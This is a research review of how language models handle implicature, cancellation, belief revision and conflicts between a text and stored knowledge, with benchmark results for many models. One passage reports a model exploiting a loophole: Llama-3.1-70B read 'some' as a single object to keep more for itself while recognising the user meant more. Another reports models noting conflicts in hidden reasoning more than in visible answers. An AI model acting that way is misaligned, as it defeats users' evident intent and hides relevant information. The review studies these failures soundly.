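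Spychalska and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller in which people took into account how much the speaker had seen. A speaker looked inside either all three letters or only two and said that some had checks inside. Participants then bet on how many letters had checks. They bet much less on three than on two if the speaker had looked inside all three, but there was no difference if the speaker had looked inside only two. But people don't always take this into account. In another experiment, up to 45% of responses were that a player who saw only some of the cards could not say "some of the cards are hearts" when all of them were.

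A designer who wants "no" to be the correct answer about the apples could therefore add that Ben watched Lucas put everything away. This would remove one good reason for a careful reader to avoid inferring "not all", though it wouldn't settle the dispute over the two readings.

### Keeping the model fixed and varying its reasoning

Kou and colleagues (October 2026) studied which reading a model chooses and whether reasoning changes that choice. In a typical item, a speaker says, "Some teenagers criticize Guy." The model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all teenagers criticize Guy. A yes counts as the pragmatic reading, and a no counts as the literal one.

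The items for "some" and "or" come from a collection introduced in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020). A program generated the collection's 25,500 sentence pairs from templates written by linguists. The main results use only 26 to 33 items per word, each asked three times, but the researchers repeated the test for many of the models with 300 items per word.

They had each model answer without reasoning and then with as much reasoning as it chose to write, up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). For models that always reason, they inserted an empty reasoning trace as the "without" condition. For some models, including GPT-5, they compared the lowest and highest effort settings. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain a change in its answers. Their measure of the chosen reading is

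R = the share of definite answers that follow the pragmatic reading, averaged over items

and the effect of reasoning is R with reasoning minus R without it. For "some", Qwen3-8B's R fell from 29.5% to about 1%, an effect of −28.2 points. R is not an accuracy score, because both readings are legitimate.

### The shift towards the literal reading

Reasoning made 30 of the 40 open models read at least one of the words "some" and "or" more literally. Four models moved the other way, one moved towards the literal reading only when the options were yes and no, and five showed no significant change. A model counted as shifting if its reading of either word changed significantly. Even so, chance would produce only about two literal shifts among 40 models, so it can't explain 30. But the models are not independent, since many come from the same family or learned from one another's outputs.

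The table shows the change in R, in percentage points, for some of the open and closed models. The last two columns come from a version with three options, and "n.s." means the change in the yes/no version was not statistically significant.

| Model | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
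| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 (n.s.) | −20.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 (n.s.) | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4 (n.s.) | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 (n.s.) | −5.1 | −15.6 |

The effect is less common among closed models. Only GPT-5 clearly read both "some" and "or" more literally when it reasoned more. GPT-5.4 did so only for "or", and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change significantly on either word.

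Reasoning did not make models more literal about everything. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers, such as "I've been bored at work" in reply to "Do you want a new challenge?" It also rose by 22.2 points on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted ("Ana stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke), and by 10.7 points on figurative language. Fourteen models were tested on two further sets, one of indirect answers and one of presuppositions, and none got significantly worse on either.

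One explanation is that an indirect answer makes little sense until the listener works out what it implies, so reasoning can only help. But "Some teenagers criticize Guy" makes sense as it stands, so a model can use its reasoning to check what strictly follows from the sentence.

People who take longer tend to be more pragmatic. Heyman and Schaeken found that the faster students responded to sentences such as "Some oaks are trees", the more likely they were to be consistently literal. The comparison with models is loose, because Heyman and Schaeken compared different people, who took about two seconds per sentence, whereas Kou and colleagues compared a model with itself. But the finding is a reason not to treat a reasoning trace as a slower version of what a human listener does.

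### How much the form of the question matters

If a model just started answering "no" more often, it would seem to become more literal in the yes/no version. To check for this, Kou and colleagues also asked whether the speaker's sentence left open the possibility that the second statement was true, a question to which "no" is the pragmatic answer.

For Qwen3-8B, the result reversed, and reasoning raised the pragmatic share by 22.7 points, from almost zero. The model therefore answered "no" more often after reasoning, whichever reading that answer stood for, and a growing preference for "no" could explain much of its shift. Such a preference does not explain the results for Qwen3.5-9B, whose pragmatic share fell by 31.7 points on the reworded question, or for gpt-oss-20b, whose share fell by 11.7 points for "some". Nor does it explain GPT-5's results. When the researchers removed the speaker's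 sentence, GPT-5 answered "yes" more often at high effort, which should have made it look more pragmatic.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias. With reasoning, it was more likely to say yes even when there was no speaker's sentence to judge, and it gave a smaller share of pragmatic answers to the reworded question than it did without reasoning. Much of its apparent move towards the pragmatic reading is therefore a move towards answering "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the pragmatic reading on both forms of the question, and hardly changed when it had three options.

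The version with three options avoids yes/no bias, but the model has to assume that the first sentence is true and decide whether the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. This is close to a logic exercise, and the right answer is "may be true or false" when the first sentence has "some" and the second has "not all". Kou and colleagues accept that this version moves the question away from what the speaker believes. A shift in answers to it shows that models become better at logic, or at least more inclined to use it, but doesn't show that they would misjudge a speaker.

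Some of the items are also strange. In one, the speaker says, "All teenagers criticize Guy," and the model must say whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. If "some" always means "not all", the answer is yes, which is presumably the answer in the pragmatic key. But few listeners would draw that conclusion, and a model that switches to no after reasoning has arguably improved. The main results combine such pairs with the ordinary ones, though the type of pair can matter a great deal. On "some", reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's pragmatic share by 59.7 points when both sentences were negated and raised it by 56.2 points when only the first was.

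Several models do shift toward literal readings, but the size of the shift is uncertain, especially in Qwen3-8B, which the paper covers in the most detail.

### Where in the trace the answer changes

To see when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues had models answer at successive points in their reasoning traces. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading of "some" in 35.8% of cases. That share rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. The starting figure is a little higher than the earlier one because these results come from the larger set of items. The pattern for "or" was similar.

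They conclude that models first consider the pragmatic reading and then cancel it. The later fall in the pragmatic share appears in almost every model they tested this way, but the early rise appears in fewer. In Qwen3-32B, for example, the share was already 17.2 points lower after 128 tokens.

The early rise is also harder to interpret. Models often begin a trace by restating the question, so a cut after 128 tokens may come before Qwen3-8B has considered either reading. Since its answers depend on whether "yes" or "no" is the pragmatic answer, an early preference for "yes" could produce the same rise. Making the cuts with the reworded question would test this.

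Individual traces give some support to the researchers' account. In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces about "some", the answer was pragmatic at one or more early cuts and literal at the end. But this figure counts a trace if any of up to eight cuts gave a pragmatic answer, so it is bound to be higher than the share at a typical cut.

The researchers had also predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the change. These words appeared there in only 20.6% of the traces that changed, and were just as common in traces that didn't. The trigger for the change is therefore still unknown.

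The amount of reasoning can reverse the effect. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 128 tokens with a remark about limited time, the model chose the pragmatic reading of "some" in 66.7% of cases, more than twice as often as without reasoning. It chose that reading less often than without reasoning only when it could write more than 512 tokens. Two people using the same model with different reasoning limits could therefore get opposite impressions of how it interprets "some".

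### Which stage of training makes models literal

A model's reading without reasoning also depends on its training. Kou and colleagues tested versions of several models saved at different stages of training. The table shows how often each version chose the pragmatic reading of "some" without reasoning.

| Model family | Stage | Pragmatic reading of "some" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Base model | 75.6% |
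| | After training on reasoning traces | 39.7% |
| | After preference tuning | 53.8% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 32.1% |
| Tülu-3 | After training on example answers | 46.2% |
| | After preference tuning | 14.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 14.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Base model | 43.6% |
| | After training on example answers | 42.3% |
| | After preference tuning | 37.2% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 24.4% |

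Reinforcement learning here rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The researchers had predicted that it would make models literal. The largest drop in pragmatic readings did come at that stage in OLMo-2, but in OLMo-3 it came from training on reasoning traces, and in Tülu-3 it came from preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. OLMo-3's base model was as pragmatic after reinforcement learning on maths alone as it had been before, at 78.2%.

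Training on reasoning traces doesn't always have this effect either. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 chose the pragmatic reading in 85.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for its base model. No single kind of training explains all of these results, and the versions differ in both training data and method.

### Attempts to restore the pragmatic reading

If the pragmatic reading appears early in a trace, one could use the early answer. Kou and colleagues did this for questions about what the speaker of a sentence with "some" or "or" believes, taking the answer after 128 tokens of the trace. On new items, Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading 20.5% of the time, up from 1.2%, and a DeepSeek model of the same size did so 8.1% of the time, up from 2.2%. The models still gave the literal answer most of the time. Accuracy on questions with a literal answer key didn't fall,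 but only because the method was not applied to those questions.

The method also assumes that the pragmatic reading should be restored. It relies on the presence of "some" or "or" in the speaker's sentence, not on evidence that the speaker knew all the facts, so it would apply the "not all" reading even if the speaker had checked only half of them.

Beginning the reasoning trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey raised Qwen3.5-9B's pragmatic share for "some" from 1.3% to 44.9%, while a neutral sentence of the same length raised it to only 11.5%. The benefit was unclear in Qwen3-8B, where the sentence about intention raised the share from 0% to 12.8%, but a sentence telling the model to check what the words strictly entail raised it to 9.0%. Park and colleagues had trained a version of Qwen3-8B to consider what else a speaker could have said, and its share reached 19.2%.

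### Other pairs of words

People readily infer "not all" from "some", but they are less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Ye-eun Cho tested whether models show such differences, using 60 word pairs, each in 100 sentences. The models, from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, are small and fairly old.

Cho used two methods. One compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations of "The movie is good", namely "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The other asked the model directly what it could conclude. The two sets of results were only weakly related, with correlations no higher than 0.27. The first method may be biased against the pragmatic reading, because "The movie is not excellent" has an extra word, which tends to make a sentence less probable.

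The form of the question mattered too. Qwen2-7B's answers varied considerably from pair to pair when it judged one conclusion at a time, but when it had to choose between the two conclusions, it picked the pragmatic one for almost every pair under two of the three prompts. Such uniform answers don't match human judgments, because people treat "warm" and "some" differently. The pragmatic conclusion was also always option 1, so a model that always chose the first option would get a perfect score.

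Even where a model's answers varied, it isn't clear that they varied as people's do. Cho arranged the pairs by how strongly they invite the inference, but doesn't say whether people or the models determined that order.

The effect of reasoning also differs between word pairs. For pairs such as "good" and "excellent", Kou and colleagues found that reasoning slightly raised Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic answers, from 4.9% to 10.4%, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 41.7 percentage points. Results for "some" and "or" therefore don't reliably show how reasoning affects weaker words in general.

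### Knowing what was meant and answering literally

A model can identify what a speaker means and still act on a more literal reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of an object, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's request, which was for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials (66%), and it generally did so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000. But when asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered "more than one", as did all the other large models.

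In one reply, Llama-3.1-70B wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that it would take the smallest possible quantity so that it could keep as many pencils as possible. This explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, but it fits the model's correct answers about what the user wanted.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about implicature. The model chose between "one" and "more than one" rather than between "not all" and "possibly all", and the instructions gave it a reason to give away little. Reasoning models also weren't especially literal here, since versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces tended to give away more than one object. But the experiment does show why a literal response is weak evidence that a model missed the meaning.

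The reasoning traces contain similar cases. In one that Kou and colleagues print, a model judges whether "Some elephants are mammals" describes the facts well. It writes that all elephants are mammals, so the sentence may not be the most precise, but that the description only has to be good, not the best. When the researchers cut the trace at that point, the model accepted the sentence. It had identified the problem but applied a lower standard, as a tolerant person might.

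A pragmatic answer can be equally uninformative, because a model may reach it without relying on the speaker's words. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), two models got every "some"/"all" item right without seeing what the speaker had said.

A better test keeps the sentence the same and changes what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which a speaker who says "some" has checked either every object or only part of the set. A panel with doctoral-level training judged 24 of these and found "some" misleading in all 12 where the speaker had checked everything, and fine in all 12 where the speaker hadn't. A model that always read "some" the same way would give the same answer in both kinds of scenario.

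Most models' answers changed little depending on whether the speaker had checked everything. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's pragmatic share was only 4.2 points higher when the speaker had done so. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose answers clearly depended on the speaker's knowledge, but less so with more reasoning. Its difference was 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort.

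## Later remarks that withdraw what a speaker implied

A speaker can also change what a listener should infer by adding a remark. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo can infer that buying drinks for Cai would help. If Aya then adds that Cai must have done it by now, the sentence about drinks stays the same, but Bo has much less reason to think that buying them would help. This kind of cancellation depends on common sense rather than on a pair of words such as "some" and "all".

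The example comes from ImplicatureX, a benchmark that Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. They conclude that models are worse than people both at drawing such inferences and at revising them. The evidence is stronger for the first claim, because some models rejected many inferences from everyday dialogue but became less confident of nearly all those they had accepted when a later remark withdrew them.

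### The items and the people who judged them

ImplicatureX has 271 items of four kinds.

| Source | Items | What someone says or writes | What it implies | Cancelling remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls, "some" | 46 | Some places "nail them for tax". | Not all places do. | They all do that now. |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | 31 | Researchers have developed strains of Fuji apple that age as well as Granny apples. | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples. | Flaws in the experiments cast doubt on this. |
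| Short invented exchanges | 144 | Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. | Bo can help by buying drinks. | Cai must have done it by now. |
| Phone calls, other inferences | 50 | "We're close to the golf course." | They play golf near their home. | The house is taking up their time. |

The researchers wrote the cancelling remarks for the first three kinds. In the last kind, which they call "naturally occurring", one of the callers really made the remark.

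Two trained linguists judged the same batch of about 53 items, seven of which the researchers had deliberately made faulty. In 85% of cases, the linguists agreed on whether the inference was plausible. But only five items were rejected by both, so at least two of the deliberate faults were missed by one or both linguists. One of them then checked the remaining batches alone. The researchers then replaced 18 inferences and 27 cancelling remarks and dropped seven items.

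To compare models with people, the researchers had 90 native English speakers rate how likely each inference was, from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"). Five people rated each version of an item, and nobody saw the same item both with and without the cancelling remark.

### How the scores work

Each model read the text and chose whether the proposed interpretation was true or false. Let *p* be the probability it gave to "true" before the cancelling remark, and *p′* the probability afterwards. Each score is the share of items that meet a condition:

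- recognition: p > 0.5
- cancellation: p′ < p
- belief update: p > 0.5 and p′ < p

A model can therefore pass the belief-update test by lowering the probability it assigns to the inference from 99% to 98%, even though 98% is still close to certainty. A model whose probabilities moved up or down at random would also pass the cancellation test about half the time.

The human scores use a more forgiving standard. The researchers adjusted each person's ratings for their average and spread, and counted an inference as recognized if its mean adjusted rating was above zero. A person who gave uncancelled inferences a 4 and cancelled ones a 2 would have an average of 3, so the 4 would count as recognition, but a model that was equally undecided, at 50%, would fail. Unlike the models, the raters had also practised on six examples, and had to try again if they rated an uncancelled inference as unlikely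 or a cancelled one as likely.

### Results on everyday dialogue

Large models matched people at recognizing the inferences from "some" and from news articles. On the invented exchanges, the best of them, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, recognized 81%, compared with 91% for people. (Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's recognition on the "some" items from 80% to 67%, in line with the shift towards literal readings that Kou and colleagues found.)

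The gap was widest on the 50 naturally occurring inferences. Among the large models in the paper's main comparison, the best recognition score was 60% and the best belief-update score was 40%, compared with 78% and 72% for people. The table also includes two small models from the full results. Its last column is not in the paper but is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Recognized | Less sure after the remark | Belief update | Less sure, among inferences it had recognized |
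|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 66% | 48% | 24 of 39 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 70% | 72% | 54% | 27 of 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 60% | 36% | 18 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 78% | 40% | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 42% | 84% | 40% | 20 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 38% | 28% | 14 of 22 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 44% | 36% | 34% | 17 of 22 |
| People | 78% | 92% | 72% | 36 of 39 |

Qwen3-32B's low belief-update score with reasoning comes almost entirely from the inferences it never accepted. After the cancelling remarks, it became less sure of 20 of the 21 inferences it had accepted, about the same proportion as people. Llama-3.3-70B accepted more inferences (30) but became less sure of only 18, which is too close to half to show that it understood those remarks.

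The low recognition scores are also hard to interpret, because "true" is the correct answer for every item. A model that always answers "true" would score 100%, and Qwen3-0.6B, which accepted none of the 271 inferences, scored 0%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues write that most of the large models did worse than chance on the naturally occurring items, but a score below 50% here shows a leaning towards "false" rather than confusion. That leaning can be reasonable, since people who live near a golf course don't necessarily play golf. A person can express this doubt by choosing 5 out of 7, while a model must answer true or false.

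### Answering without seeing the dialogue

To test how much the models relied on the speakers' words, the researchers removed the dialogue and asked whether each interpretation was true according to the model's prior knowledge. Nine of the 28 model versions accepted every "some" inference this way, though the paper's text singles out only two. One such inference, "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax," is plausible whatever anyone has said.

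On the naturally occurring items, Gemma 3-4B accepted 92% of the inferences without the dialogue and 70% with it, so its high recognition score probably reflects a tendency to answer "true". The dialogue made no clear difference for Llama-3.3-70B, which accepted 64% without it and 60% with it. GPT-5.4 with reasoning accepted 20% without the dialogue and 44% with it, which makes it a better example than Gemma of a model drawing inferences from what the speakers said, despite its lower score. The prompts with and without the dialogue were worded differently, which may explain some of these changes.

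### Denials, supporting remarks and irrelevant remarks

To test whether models fail because the cancelling remarks are too indirect, the researchers replaced the naturally occurring remarks with blunt denials such as "Though, I don't mean to imply that…", followed by the inference. The share of items on which the model became less sure rose from 60% to 84% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 38% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that difficulty with negation may explain some of the remaining errors.

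For GPT-5.4, the scoring method is a likelier explanation. The researchers couldn't read its probabilities directly, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If all ten answers were "false" before the remark, the number of "true" answers couldn't fall, and the item was scored as a failure. GPT-5.4 had accepted only 44% of the inferences, so 50% may be close to the highest score it could have reached. Ten answers can also miss small changes. If a model's real probability fell from 98% to 90%, the counts would show a fall only about 58% of the time.

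The researchers also tried remarks that support the inference and remarks unrelated to it. GPT-5.4 with reasoning kept its view after 96% of the unrelated remarks. It passed the test for supporting remarks on 32% of items and the belief-update test on 34% (the paper's text gives 32% for both). The researchers conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. A model passes the irrelevant-remark test if its answer stays on the same side of 50%, even if that answer was wrong from the start, so Qwen3-0.6B scored 100% by rejecting everything. To pass the supporting-remark test, a model must become more confident, but an increase in confidence can't be detected in GPT-5.4 if all ten of its answers were already "true".

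The irrelevant remarks are a better test for surface cues, because the researchers took them from other items, where they served as cancellations. A model that reacts to any remark that sounds like a cancellation should change its answer here too. Most models rarely did so on the naturally occurring items. On the "some" items, however, GPT-5.4 without reasoning switched sides in 24% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B in 41%. They may have reacted to the word "all" regardless of what it referred to. But a remark like "I think they all do that now" fits many conversations, so some of the borrowed remarks may have cancelled the inference in their new context too. The paper reports no human ratings of these pairs, which would show how many did.

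### Withdrawing a reason that the answer doesn't need

A later remark can also remove one reason for a conclusion while leaving another in place. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a rule that selects the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. After the model chooses B, the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. Under the rule, the answer is still B, who has the highest score. In another version, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer changes.

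Ten open models all answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. The 93.1% doesn't show that the models reconsidered the scores properly, because a model that crossed out B and picked the best of the others would be right every time the answer should change. That model would also be wrong every time the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, with scores of 100% and 17.1%. In their written reasoning, some models appeared to exclude the candidate who had lost priority.

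The models may have taken "withdraw" to apply to the candidate, or assumed that nobody would repeat a question whose answer hadn't changed. The main results include no human scores, so we don't know how often people would make the same mistake. The problem also appears on logic problems from a collection called FOLIO, where accuracy was 81.3% when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay the same. But on short stories about people and places, the models did slightly better when the answer should stay the same.

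When the models were allowed to reason briefly, their accuracy on the unchanged selection problems rose from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence added only 8.6 points. Further training on the selection task brought all five to at least 98.8%, but improved their accuracy on unchanged answers in the three other collections by only 2 to 6 points on average, so most of what they learned was specific to the selection task.

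### Noticing that a fact matters without changing the answer

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found that models made the opposite error and kept conclusions they should have dropped. Their conversations give general rules that allow exceptions, as "birds fly" allows for penguins, and then add one fact at a time. The names are made up, so models can't answer from stored knowledge. After each new fact, the model says whether a conclusion still holds and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

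When GPT-5-mini had accepted a conclusion and the next fact defeated it, the model correctly labelled 95.4% of these facts as weakening the conclusion but correctly revised its answer in only 20.3% of cases. GPT-5.1 revised correctly in just 3.5%. Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate after supporting facts than after weakening ones when it answered without reasoning, but the gap was only about one point when it used reasoning.

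Sadhu and colleagues call this gap confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. A preference for "yes" would also produce the gap, because "yes" is the correct answer after a supporting fact. But such a preference can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's gap, because the model had almost no gap on a second set of problems, about properties that members of a category inherit.

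The correct labels also do not prove that a model has understood the new fact. When the researchers asked about the fact's effect before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling facts that weaken the conclusion fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The researchers did not compare the models with people.

Dokme and Heck had found that a changed detail can be read from a model's internal values. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) could read the changed detail this way even when open models answered with the outdated value.

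The errors in these two experiments may both arise because models rely on explicit signals of change. In the selection task, the user openly withdraws something, and models tend to change too much. In *DERELAB*, the model must infer that a new fact defeats the conclusion, and it often changes too little. However, the tasks and models also differ in other ways. Researchers could test the idea by expressing the same change openly in one conversation and indirectly in another.

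### Changes that a later remark only suggests

Models also have difficulty with indirect changes in long conversations. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark undermines an earlier one without explicitly contradicting it. In one, the user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg. The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, answered 55.2% of the questions about the scenarios correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly.

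Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. In some scenarios, a new fact directly replaces an old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. For these, Gemini-3.1-pro was right 92% of the time when asked whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if it did. For knock-on effects such as the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%.

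Some of the answers counted as wrong may be sensible. One question begins "Since the user rides a bike every day" and asks for a maintenance plan. That claim is the latest statement in the conversation, so a model could take it to mean that the user is cycling again.

Even an explicit clarification may not fully undo an early assumption. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models vague requests and clarified them later. In their opening example, a user wants a memo for a "review", and the assistant assumes this is a board meeting until the user explains that it is an engineering postmortem. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded in 42.8% of tasks when the vague request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first. The same model graded the results, so the exact figures are uncertain.

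In a small follow-up test, telling the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%. Those percentages are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40, which would be too few cases to show that the instruction works reliably.

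## Statements that contradict common knowledge or each other

Some edits add a remark that cancels something a speaker only implied, so everything the speaker said can still be true. Other edits conflict with something stated or known. Researchers use words like "inconsistent" and "contradictory" for three types of conflict, which call for different answers.

| What the text clashes with | Example | A good answer |
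|---|---|---|
| Common sense | A birthday cake changes colour whenever someone claps. | Follow the text. |
| A fact the model learned in training | "The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now." | Follow the text if the question is about the text. Otherwise, point out the error. |
| Another statement in the same text | A witness tells police that a car was blue, then swears that it was green. | Report both statements. |

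The cake example is from PragWorld, which labels this edit "inconsistent data". The label is a little misleading because no other line of the dialogue contradicts the edited line. GPT-3.5 did about as well on PragWorld's few examples of this edit as on the unedited dialogues. The witness example is from *RefusalBench* (2025), where the correct response is to decline to name a colour because the statements conflict.

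### Stories and advice

Suppose a nurse in a novel tells a new mother that honey is safe for newborns. If a reader asks what the nurse said about honey, the model should answer that she said it is safe. But if a parent pastes in a leaflet containing the same sentence and asks for a feeding plan, the model should warn that honey can give babies botulism. The reader is only asking what happens in the novel, but the parent needs to know what is safe, and the leaflet can be wrong about that.

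Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that a relevant text should always take priority over stored knowledge, because the world changes. The rule makes sense for a news article that is newer than the model, but a model that followed it would also repeat the leaflet's mistake.

Some evidence suggests that models keep an explicit story apart from the real world. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Gemma 3-27B's internal values. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed how the classifier labelled answers to questions about the story's subject. But after a role-play in which the model appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras,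 the labels for questions about chakras reversed. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions was still 95%. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and the story and the role-play differed in topic as well as form.

### Imaginary facts, which a model can't recall

A model can answer correctly without reading a text that agrees with what it already knows, and it can answer wrongly even if it has correctly read a text that contradicts what it knows. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) avoided both problems by using invented facts. The models it tested are now obsolete, but the method is still useful.

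They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and wrote three versions of the text for each:

- Supported: "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights."
- Contradicting: she fought for immigrants' rights.
- Imaginary: "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights."

The model had to copy its answer from the text or write "None" if the text didn't contain one. All the models did almost perfectly on the supported and imaginary texts. On the contradicting texts, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100. GPT-4 also scored below 70 with one prompt, but another prompt almost removed the problem. Llama 2 and Mixtral were nearly unaffected. In 93% of the errors on these texts, the models wrote "None" rather than the real-world answer, possibly because the false statement made them less likely to recognize that the text answered the question.

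Basmov and colleagues then edited the texts so that they no longer stated the fact. In the edited versions, the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights, or were unlikely to have done so, or might have, or would have if they had belonged to a progressive society. The correct answer to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" was always "None". Most models did reasonably well on "not", but all did much worse on "might" and "would have". In nearly 95% of ChatGPT's errors, it answered as though the text had stated the fact.

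Some of these errors are less serious than they look, because the format allowed only an unhedged answer or "None". Someone who reads that the Zogloxians "might have" fought for women's rights could reasonably reply "perhaps women's rights" if hedging were allowed. The format doesn't excuse answering "women's rights" when the text says they "would have" fought for them, since that suggests they did not.

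Stored knowledge also affected the models' answers about hypothetical texts. Models wrongly gave an answer more often when the hypothetical fact was true in reality. Most of them were more often correct when it was false, but partly because a false statement made them more likely to write "None" whatever the grammar. A test that used only false statements would therefore have overstated how well these models understood "might".

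### Current models on invented versions of real texts

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to longer texts and newer models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the names, numbers and dates, with rules to keep the text coherent. For example, if an article says that 9 of 14 casualties were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up.

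All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions. Extra reasoning didn't close gpt-oss-20b's gap, which was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

The models were rarely reciting the real answers, since only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the answer for the real article. Familiarity seems to help less directly, perhaps by making the relations between people and events easier to follow.

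Flaws in the fictitious articles could also produce part of the gap. If a replacement made an answer in the key wrong, it would lower scores only on questions whose answers changed, which is consistent with scores on the other questions mostly holding up. Fifteen people checked the material, but they had to correct almost half of the AI-drafted questions and answers, so a few errors may remain.

Accuracy was lowest when Tighidet and colleagues replaced about half of the names and numbers in an article, and partly recovered when they replaced them all. A half-changed article contains false claims about people the model has stored information about, while a fully changed one is closer to a text about an unfamiliar subject, such as the Zogloxians. An edit to a single fact about a famous person may therefore test how well a model sets aside stored knowledge as much as how well it reads.

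### Documents that argue for a wrong answer

Earlier studies disagree about whether models follow a text that contradicts their knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 experiment, in which they followed the text 96% of the time. The first swapped a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If so, a convincing document can mislead a model more easily than tests with one-word edits suggest.

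Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that a text changed models' answers more easily for fixed facts than for facts that change over time or are in dispute. Supplying a text to bring a model up to date therefore works less well for the facts most likely to be out of date.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro tell the user about the contradiction. They chose 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. An AI then wrote documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

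When the models saw such a document with the multiple-choice question, they usually chose the document's answer. This may not be an error, because a person given a document and a question may assume the answer should come from the document. Either way, a helpful reply would mention the conflict. Only about a third of the replies did, including those for two older question sets. Psychology documents misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open models (Qwen and DeepSeek) noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning traces than in the answers users would see.

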